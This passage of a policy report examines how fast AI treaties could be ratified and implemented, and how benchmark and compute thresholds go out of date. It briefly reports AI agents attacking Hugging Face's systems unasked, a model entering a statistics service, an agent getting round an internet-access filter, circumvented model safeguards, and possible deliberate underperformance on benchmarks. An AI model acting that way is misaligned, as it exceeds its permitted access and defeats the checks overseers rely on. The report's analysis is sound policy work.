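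Negotiators would also have to choose how many ratifications to require. Under the Framework Convention's rule, an AI treaty could enter into force among small countries that build no frontier models. If the treaty required ratification by the United States and China, it would cover most of the important developers from the start, but either country could block it for decades. As a compromise, duties such as incident reporting could take effect early, and the more burdensome limits could take effect only after both countries had joined.

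### The American routes

The United States can bind itself in several ways, and the president usually has some choice between them. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Korula cites a calculation that the 34 senators from the seventeen smallest states could block one while representing about 7 percent of the population. In practice a treaty needs support from both parties, which also lets senators bargain over other issues. Haftel and Thompson note that Republicans held up the New START arms treaty in 2010 for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. The Senate still approved it within nine months of signature.

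Delay also leaves time for other events to prevent ratification. Korula summarises research suggesting that the Senate would probably have approved SALT II, the arms treaty President Jimmy Carter signed in 1979, if it had voted early. Then American officials announced that a Soviet brigade was stationed in Cuba, and at the end of the year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The treaty was never ratified. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if a dispute over Taiwan or chip exports broke out while senators were holding hearings.

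A president can instead make an executive agreement, which binds the United States internationally just as a treaty does. Some need approval from a simple majority in each house of Congress. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, too few to approve a treaty. Others rest only on the president's constitutional powers or existing laws, and can take effect the day they are signed. Obama joined the Paris Agreement this way, arguing that its binding parts needed no new legislation.

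Approval by both houses of Congress can take longer than approval by the Senate alone. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon signed two arms control agreements with the Soviet Union on the same day. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in August by 88 votes to 2. The agreement that froze missile launchers went to both houses, which gave final approval only at the end of September. Both agreements entered into force on 3 October. Approval by both houses needs only a simple majority in each, so it is more likely to succeed when opinion is divided, but it also requires a second debate, in the House of Representatives.

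A president can join an agreement faster by acting alone, but a successor can leave it just as easily. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined it in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. A president also could not use this route for every AI agreement, because a 1961 law forbids the president to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Whether a frontier model counts as an armament is an open question, and senators who opposed an agreement would have an incentive to argue that it does.

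The president's choice also affects whether the United States has a law in place when the agreement becomes binding. If the president alone accepted the testing duty, the country would be bound at once, but making developers comply would almost certainly require a statute. The United States took the opposite approach to the Genocide Convention. The Senate approved it in 1986 on condition that Congress pass the required law before ratification, and the United States ratified it in 1988, almost forty years after President Harry Truman had submitted it to the Senate.

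The North American Free Trade Agreement is the best model for a government that wants to join an AI agreement quickly and comply with it. A single act of Congress approved the trade agreement in 1993 and made the necessary changes to American law. A similar act could approve an AI agreement, create the testing duty and fund the agency to enforce it. It would need only simple majorities, although a filibuster can in effect raise the Senate's requirement to 60 votes. Companies that disliked the tests could also oppose the agreement and the law in the same debate.

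## How long it takes to turn a ratified treaty into enforced law

The implementation lag is hard to measure because few treaties have a body that tracks every party's laws, though the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

### Chemical weapons laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Article VII obliges each party to apply the treaty's prohibitions to everyone in its territory, with criminal penalties. The parties report their laws to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). After six years, a third of them had complete laws, according to OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at its Twelfth Session* (2007). After 28 years, two thirds did, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

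| Year | Parties | Parties with complete laws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 154 | 51 | 33% |
| 2006 | 181 | 72 | 40% |
| 2007 | 182 | 77 | 42% |
| 2012 | 188 | 88 | 47% |
| 2013 (new criteria) | 189 | 107 | 57% |
| 2024 | 193 | 128 | 66% |
| 2025 | 193 | 130 | 67% |

The figures before and after 2013 are not comparable because the parties changed the criteria that year. A law now counts as complete if it contains the provisions that even a party without a chemical industry needs, including definitions, controls on the listed chemicals, prohibitions, and penalties. Most of the jump between 2012 and 2013 probably comes from this change.

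The number of parties with complete laws grew by about four a year from 2003 to 2012 and by about two a year from 2013 to 2025. At the recent rate, the remaining 63 parties would need another thirty years. The early percentages slightly understate the parties' progress, since 28 states joined between 2003 and 2007 and most new members arrive without a complete law. A party can also be removed from the count. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2012) reported the same total as a year earlier, because Morocco had completed its laws but new information disqualified another party.

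The OPCW relies on what governments tell it. Some entries are old, such as those for Kiribati and Niue, which date from 2010. It counts laws, not prosecutions, so its reports do not show how many parties have ever enforced theirs.

For an AI treaty, the experience of states with large industries is more relevant than the total for all states. The United Kingdom passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States ratified four days before the convention entered into force, but Congress passed the implementing law only in October 1998, and the Commerce Department published its chemical industry regulations in late December 1999. The United States therefore took two years and eight months to put its rules in place, even though it was rich, had experienced regulators, and had companies that supported the convention.

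Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention named national authorities much faster than they passed laws. In 2003, 82 percent had named the authority that the convention requires, but only 33 percent had complete laws. By 2025 every party except Somalia had named an authority. However, naming one can mean giving the OPCW a single official's contact details, so a state that reported establishing a regulator under an AI treaty might also be far from inspecting anyone.

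### What the help achieved

In October 2003 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003) to speed up countries that were slow to implement the treaty in domestic law. According to a US diplomatic cable, published as Scoop's *Cablegate*, India and Iran threatened to block the plan. The compromise text called it "imperative" that parties meet their obligations by the 2005 annual conference, where they would decide on "appropriate measures, if necessary".

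Only about 59 parties had complete laws when the conference met in November 2005, judging by the OPCW's later figures. The conference urged the others to report what they were doing, and 101 of the 105 parties that were still late in August 2007 had done so. Thirteen parties completed their laws in the year after the conference and five in the next reporting period. The deadline seems to have helped for a while, although the OPCW was also sending staff to capitals to help draft laws.

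In the year to July 2025 the OPCW continued this help, commenting on the legislation of six states and going through the drafts of Namibia and São Tomé and Príncipe with their officials. It also paired experienced authorities with newer ones, such as India's with Kenya's. At a conference for African states, delegates practised arguing for a law at home through role play.

Of the 27 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention that had reported no implementing law at all, 25 said they had a draft. Some drafts had been stuck for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia had dropped theirs and were starting again. Some governments told the OPCW that other issues were more pressing. Others said that elections had brought in ministers who had never heard of the subject, or that their ministries could not agree. Only a few said they lacked the expertise to write the law.

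These reasons fit the managerial account in that nobody gained much by being late, but help with legal drafting addresses the rarest of them. The OPCW now also seeks support from politicians. In July 2025 it invited a delegation from the Marshall Islands that included three members of parliament, who discussed their bill and promised to see it through.

Rich countries also delay treaty legislation when it is a low priority. Iceland has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since it entered into force and still has only part of the required law. A country with no chemical weapons and almost no chemical industry can easily let such a bill wait. An AI bill would get more attention in a country with a frontier developer, though much of it would come from the developer's lobbyists.

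### Revising a list that states have copied

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention changed its list of chemicals in 2019. Five years after the change became binding, the OPCW knew of only 82 parties, or 43 percent, where it had taken effect in domestic law. Another 12 were still amending their laws. The other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

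A law could be complete and still be out of date. All 23 parties in Eastern Europe had complete laws in 2025, but only 12 had confirmed that the new chemicals were covered. In the group of Western states, 21 of 29 had confirmed this. The OPCW found that some parties copy the convention's list into a statute, a regulation or an export control list, and the copy stays out of date until somebody amends it.

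Slow implementation would harm an AI treaty more, because the parties would want to revise its tests and thresholds far more often than once in two decades. If half the parties were still applying the original tests five years after a revision, their regulators would be checking for abilities that every new model has and missing the ones that worried the negotiators.

### A standard that needed no ratification

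The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its standards are not treaties, so governments can apply them without ratifying anything. In 2019 it revised its Recommendation 15 to cover companies that exchange or hold crypto-assets. Countries had to regulate these companies like other financial institutions, and FATF refined what it expected of supervisors in 2021 and 2023, according to the Cypriot university NUP (2026). FATF's "Travel Rule", which already applied to bank transfers, now also required crypto companies to pass on the sender's and recipient's names with each transfer.

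By 2024, 65 jurisdictions had passed laws to implement the Travel Rule, according to 21 Analytics, a company that sells compliance software. The number rose to 85 in 2025, or 73 percent of the 117 jurisdictions counted, which excluded those that ban crypto companies or plan to. FATF (2026) put the share at 83 percent (91 of 109) in July 2026, with another 11 jurisdictions still working on it. Part of the increase in the share comes from the smaller number of respondents. If 117 had responded again and none of the extra eight had a law, the share would have been 78 percent.

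Enforcement is much further behind. *FATF Finds Travel Rule Enforcement Lagging in 2026 VASP Update* (Richard M., 2026) reports that 55 of the 91 jurisdictions with a law had never issued a finding or taken any supervisory or enforcement action under it. So seven years after the standard changed, only 36 of the 109 respondents, or a third, had used such a law against a company. The article appeared on the website of Shufti, which sells identity checks and therefore gains from stricter enforcement, but it takes its figures from FATF's report.

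The quality of the rules also lagged. In 2025, only 40 of 138 jurisdictions met or mostly met the criteria for matching supervision to risk, and only one complied fully with the whole recommendation. FATF says organised criminals are using the gaps to move billions through the sector.

Still, governments legislated on crypto-assets faster than on chemical weapons, and they had two advantages. Nearly all of them already had money-laundering laws and supervisors, which they could extend to a new kind of company. FATF also publishes a list of countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks more cautious about doing business there. Even with these advantages, governments took about five years to pass 65 laws. A treaty on frontier models would start without an equivalent system in most countries, and probably without an equivalent penalty.

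The gap between passing laws and enforcing them would affect how parties judge each other. A treaty secretariat that counted testing laws could report 83 percent compliance in a year when two thirds of the parties had never questioned a developer. Some of those parties' regulators would have few companies to supervise and others would not have started work, but the count would not distinguish between them.

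### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has the longest record of lawmaking on frontier models. It wrote its AI Act as domestic-style legislation, not to implement a treaty, and could change it without asking any other government. The Act therefore shows how long it takes to pass legislation, set up regulators and begin enforcement when no ratification comes first.

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
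|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply; member states must have named their authorities | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses apply, such as AI in hiring (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
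| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products apply (originally August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

A treaty's testing duty would most resemble the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which include evaluating the most capable ones. These duties took effect a year after the Act entered into force, and no regulator could enforce them, nor could the Commission issue fines, until a year after that. During that second year, developers released better models than the ones they were selling at its start. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

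The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in July 2026, days before the first of them were due to apply. When the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it pointed out that technical standards were not ready and that member states were late in naming authorities. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so national parliaments did not have to pass the Act again. Even so, many governments took longer than the year the Act allowed, which ended in August 2025, to name a regulator and give it legal powers.

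The delay partly supports both accounts of late compliance. Companies cannot easily meet a technical duty before the standard exists, and the standard-setting bodies were behind schedule. But industry had also lobbied for more time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites the policy analyst Anton Leicht's harsher view that the Act has faltered and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile.

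A treaty could take more or less time to implement than the EU's law did. Ratification would add time, but a single country would not have to win over 27 governments and a parliament, as the EU did. Negotiators would also have settled some of the definitions, so a legislature could spend less time arguing over them. The EU chose to postpone some duties because of a shortage of standards, and it could do so lawfully. If those duties had come from a treaty, it would have been in breach unless the other parties agreed to wait.

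### What law already exists

Most other countries would start from weaker law than the EU's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reviewed individual provisions in laws, guidance, strategies and bills as of 30 July 2026, and its sample includes the EU. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how models are deployed, through its market, its region or its own rules.

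The study sorted provisions into four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. Eleven covered all four, but only five of those had more than one provision in each. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI.

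No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the public bodies in the sample that evaluate models lack the power to act on their findings. A government that joined a testing treaty could keep its existing testers, but would still need a law to give them that power.

Incident reporting would be easier to build. Four fifths of the bodies that govern AI in these jurisdictions had their mandates before general-purpose models existed, and companies already report AI incidents to them through systems designed for other purposes. A treaty on reporting could use those systems from the start. But they place duties on the businesses that deploy AI, and a hospital or bank may not know why the model it bought malfunctioned. The law would have to apply to the developer, which is usually in another country.

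The study found nearly four times as many prohibitions on how people use AI systems as on what the systems can do. A regulator can enforce a prohibition on use only after someone misuses the system, whereas a duty to test before release is meant to work earlier.

The study is a draft whose data are still changing. It deliberately leaves out the countries that host frontier developers, where a treaty would matter most. It mentions one American law, California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which places duties concerning catastrophic risks and serious incidents on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Congress could borrow its definitions for a federal law, but would have to decide whether that law replaced California's.

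Its main recommendation is that countries fill many of these gaps at home before governments agree on which capabilities to prohibit. A country that followed this advice would already have a law to amend when a treaty was agreed, as banking supervisors did when FATF began to address crypto-assets.

### Orders that took days

The American government has used existing powers to restrict frontier models as well as chips. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to them without a licence. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers the same day.

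Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties in a letter seen by Bloomberg News, whose report appeared in Business Standard as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He cited existing laws on exporting civilian technology that a rival's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic believed that officials had found a way around the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from carrying out certain cybersecurity tasks. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order, and describes it as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

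The order came three days after the models' release and needed no new statute or agency. Congress had passed the main export control law in 2018, and the Commerce Department already had officials who processed licences, so the order could use a system that had taken years to build for another purpose.

An order like this could carry out part of a testing treaty. On the day the treaty took effect for the United States, the Commerce Department could write to each developer to require a licence for every new frontier model, and grant licences only to models that had passed a test. But export law covers only foreigners, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic shut out its American customers too because it chose not to separate customers by nationality. A developer that could identify its American customers could keep selling them an untested model, which would put the United States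 in breach of the treaty.

The order also included no test that Anthropic could pass. The company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the export law does lack a public standard and a procedure for showing that a model meets it. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

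China's government has written general rules for AI almost as quickly. Its internet regulator published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and put the final version into effect that August, using broad powers it already had under statutes on cybersecurity and data. This four-month process is the best evidence that one of the two leading AI powers could put a new duty on its developers before their next models appeared. However, the final measures were milder than the draft, and the regulator could write them without the kind of negotiation among legislators and with companies' lawyers that Congress would need.

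At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against OpenAI's ChatGPT under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy within a day or so and restored it four weeks later, after making changes the authority had asked for. The GDPR had taken more than six years to go from proposal in January 2012 to application in May 2018. Italian officials could use it against a product that did not exist in 2012 because its duties cover any company that handles personal data.

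## How quickly obligations on AI go out of date

A duty that names a test score or an amount of computation depends on the state of AI when negotiators wrote it, much more than the GDPR's duties on personal data do. How long it stays useful depends on its wording and the speed of AI progress.

### How fast the leading models improve

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader up to June 2026. Half of the new leaders held the top score for about seven weeks or less, and none held it for more than 98 days.

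A regulator would not have to start again every seven weeks, though, because Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Epoch also revises old scores as new results come in. In its mid-2026 figures, GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead of the newer Claude Fable 5, but by September Claude Fable 5 was ahead. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent better than the previous best.

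Epoch AI found that the best score by an AI model rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then the pace has been steady. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the leading models from September 2024 to June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year and predicted a score of about 165 for September 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that month, and Epoch's page on the model gives it a score of 167.

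Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Epoch's index does not show this acceleration. No model released between 9 June and the end of August scored higher on it than Claude Fable 5. Amodei could still be right about unreleased models, which the index leaves out. Negotiators can reasonably plan for the steady rate, but it may not last.

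METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Length means the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon at 50 percent success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction that March lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, so the doubling time is probably somewhat longer.

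These two rates diverge greatly over the life of a treaty. In two and a half years, the horizon would grow about 20-fold at the slower rate and more than 1,000-fold at the faster one. Both rates mostly describe software work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of the models' poor vision. The drafters of a treaty on biological weapons could not simply apply the software trend.

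### Thresholds tied to a benchmark

A treaty could apply its testing duty to any model that scores above a certain level on a difficult benchmark. The benchmark would measure ability directly, but the clause would probably go out of date faster than any other.

When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer tell the best models apart. This took about fourteen months, less than a third of the four years that European states took on average to bring an environmental treaty into force for themselves.

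If negotiators in July 2025 had applied the testing duty to every model that scored above 50 percent on Tier 4, it would have covered no models at first and the leading one by September 2026. Other developers would soon have caught up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. In a few years the duty could apply to hundreds of ordinary models, and their scores would not help the regulator decide which to test first.

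The benchmark also changed during those fourteen months. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The 5 percent and 97.6 percent figures are therefore based on different sets of problems. A treaty that named the benchmark would have to specify a version. If it specified the latest one, a private organisation could change the scope of an international obligation by correcting errors in the benchmark.

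METR's time horizons have the same weakness. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, but 3 hours and 34 minutes on the larger set that METR adopted in January 2026. A treaty that covered models with a horizon above three hours would have started to cover GPT-5 even though the model had not changed. The correction in March might then have taken it out again.

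The larger set also went out of date quickly. METR had raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Just over three months later, when METR added results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even below 16 hours, the figures are rough. METR (2026) estimated that allowing for errors in the measured task lengths could cut the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60 percent cut.

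Companies would also have a reason to influence the score. Epoch AI notes that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, so some models look better than they are. If a treaty placed burdens on high-scoring models, a developer could instead gain by having its model do badly.

A treaty body could replace each benchmark when it stopped being useful. It would have plenty to choose from, since *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI added 22 benchmarks to those it tracks in about two months. Some may last longer. In one, models repeatedly play a complicated board game, and Epoch has so far seen little evidence that they learn from experience. But if the parties had to agree on a new benchmark and passing level every year or so, they would also be deciding again which companies the treaty covers.

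### Thresholds measured in computation

Laws on frontier AI more often use a compute threshold than a benchmark score, because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training the model. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models can fall below a compute threshold, whereas a fixed benchmark score comes to cover harmless models.

The size of the effect follows from a short formula. Let C be the number of operations needed today to train a model with a certain capability, and let g be the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. After t years, the same capability needs

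C ÷ gᵗ operations.

If a capability initially needs 10²⁶ operations and efficiency triples each year, then after two and a half years it needs only 6.4 × 10²⁴, about 15.6 times fewer. The United States took slightly longer than that to put its chemical weapons rules in place after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force.

Nobody knows g precisely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (plausible range five to fourteen). This corresponds to a yearly factor of about 2.8 (range 1.8 to 5.3). The table shows what this range implies for a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

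| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Needed after 1 year | After 2.5 years | After 4 years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.4 years |

Negotiators can gain time by setting the threshold below the level that worries them. If they feared what developers can do with 10²⁶ operations and set the threshold at 10²⁵, the last column gives the time before developers could reach the same capability with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. In the slow case this would take nearly four years, long enough for an average ratification. In the fast case it would take less than a year and a half. However, a lower threshold covers many harmless models from the start, and more of them each year as companies spend more on training.

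The estimate of g may also be the wrong one for this purpose. It comes mainly from how well models predict text, and nobody has shown that the computation needed for dangerous abilities falls at the same rate. Developers have also changed how they train models. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that it could improve a model with less computation in the later stages of training than by enlarging the first stage. GPT-5 nevertheless scored 150 on Epoch's index, against 138 for GPT-4.5. A threshold just below the computation used for GPT-4.5 would probably have missed this better model, released less than six months later. Epoch expected OpenAI to use more computation again for the next generation, so this may have been a temporary exception.

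Other pairs of models follow the same pattern. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. It labels both figures speculative. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out in April 2026 and scored almost the same as GPT-5 with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventh as many. Taken literally, these estimates imply that efficiency improved about 15-fold a year, far outside the range in the table. Part of the difference could come from errors in the estimates or from training aimed at benchmarks. A developer can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, and so benefit from the computation used to train that model.

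The DeepSeek figure is just below the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. By Epoch's estimates, the presumption would apply to GPT-5 but not to DeepSeek's model, which has nearly the same score. The estimates are too rough to settle whether DeepSeek's model falls below the threshold, and the EU may count operations differently.

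The Act provides for this problem. The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. It can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. This second power is probably more useful, because the Commission can apply it to the one efficient model that matters without extending the duties to dozens of others. However, the Commission can take such decisions about companies because 27 governments have already agreed to let it, while the United States and China have no common institution that either would trust to do so.

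Scher and colleagues would instead slow the growth in efficiency by restricting research on better training methods, and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If this worked, the growth factor g would fall towards 1 and the threshold would go out of date more slowly. But the restrictions would require laws that tell scientists what they may not study, which would be much harder to pass in most democracies than a duty to test a product.

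Even the quantity that an agreement measures may become outdated. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) based their discussion on the computation used in the first stage of training, which they said was only sometimes a proxy for risk. They warned that agreements might eventually have to cover later stages of training, or the computation used to run finished models. They also expected developers to get better at spreading one training run over many data centres. A state could use this to hide a large run from inspectors by keeping each site small.

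### Lists of banned uses

A ban on a use does not depend on how capable models are, so it should last longer than a rule that does. The EU's experience supports this. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act prohibited four practices, including manipulating people through techniques they do not notice and scoring citizens on their social behaviour. The final law of 2024 kept all four in some form and added others, such as inferring the emotions of employees at work. Most of the additions concerned practices already known in 2021, so they reflect changes in legislators' views more than advances in technology.

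The bans in the same proposal stayed relevant, but it contained no rules aimed at general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those only during the negotiations, which were still going on when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A treaty that only banned certain uses could have the same gap and would be harder to extend to new products.

Bans on uses also assume that a person decides how to use the system. In July 2026, during a test of their abilities, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei notes that nobody had asked them to attack those targets. A treaty forbidding states and companies to use AI for cyberattacks would not clearly have applied, because no one had chosen that use. A ban that seemed complete when models only answered questions therefore misses some of the danger from models that take actions.

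### Duties to test and report

A duty to test models before release or to report serious incidents doesn't specify a number or a technology, so it would have made sense for both GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei calls for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The tests will change, but regulators will probably still care about all four risks in ten years.

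A testing duty can still become outdated in parts, such as its definition of the models it covers. If "frontier" means the most capable models at a given date, the definition updates itself but stops covering models with older capabilities. An open-weight model released in May could be as capable as the best closed model in January and no longer count as frontier, although anyone could download it and remove its safeguards. Drafters could close this gap by also covering any model as capable as one that a regulator has already found dangerous.

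The tests also go out of date, as METR's did, and a regulator needs time to run them. METR says that a measurement takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time and about a thousand runs, and that its capacity is limited. In May 2026 it had not published figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. One or two weeks is a small part of the seven weeks for which a typical leading model stays in the lead, so testing before release is feasible. But an agency that had to test every new model from several developers would need far more staff than METR has.

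The timing of the test is the part of the duty that has become most outdated in practice. In 2024, testing before release would have seemed the obvious choice, since a model that nobody outside the company could use seemed unlikely to harm anyone. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being evaluated, as was the OpenAI model that entered the Australian statistics service. Both incidents could have happened without any developer breaching a duty to test before release. Drafters today might require some tests before a developer lets a model act on systems connected to the internet, even inside the company.

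Incident reporting depends on none of this, so it is probably the most durable obligation. It does require a clear definition of an incident, and the developer has to notice when one occurs.

These duties can also last because they require little. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release, and doubts that tests or audits will have any "teeth". He also doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a company would find hard to manipulate. Duties like these make for the shallow treaty that Downs and colleagues describe. A duty only to test will still be current in 2040, but it may never have stopped a release. To have an effect, it needs a standard that a model can fail, and that standard will need revising as often as the benchmarks do.

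### Slowing the technology instead

If the law cannot move faster, AI development could move more slowly. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The essay asked governments to act faster. By September, Amodei was also asking the industry to slow down.

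Some companies had already stopped work for short periods. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced another pause after one of its agents got round a filter on internet access during training. The pause covered all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

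These pauses show that a developer can stop quickly when it wants to, even if no law requires it. They did little to help governments catch up, because two weeks is about one percent of the four years that ratification took on average in Europe. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

Amodei proposed something longer. He wrote that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, and developers used it to make models behave as intended, the risk of a serious failure would fall greatly. Public debate would also have more time. He distinguished this from halting training. Companies would take the time they need to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

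- Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

Amodei gave slow legislation as a reason for companies to begin voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

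Slower progress would give legislatures more time and make existing rules last longer. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 6.4 × 10²⁴ after two and a half years, which is below an EU-style threshold of 10²⁵. If developers took twice as long to make the same gains, it would still need about 2.5 × 10²⁵ and the threshold would still cover it. An extra year or two would be too short for an average ratification but would roughly cover the 18 to 24 months that the IMO needs to change an annex, so slower progress would help most if a treaty already existed.

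The other companies' leaders welcomed the idea, but governments did not. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Global Times, the Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back AI in China and exclude the country from global governance. Alberto concluded that the slowdown would not happen.

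At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. A speed limit might stay current longer than a fixed threshold, because it would compare each model with the one before it. It would still need a measure of progress, though, and all the available measures have the problems described above. Amodei continued to call a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

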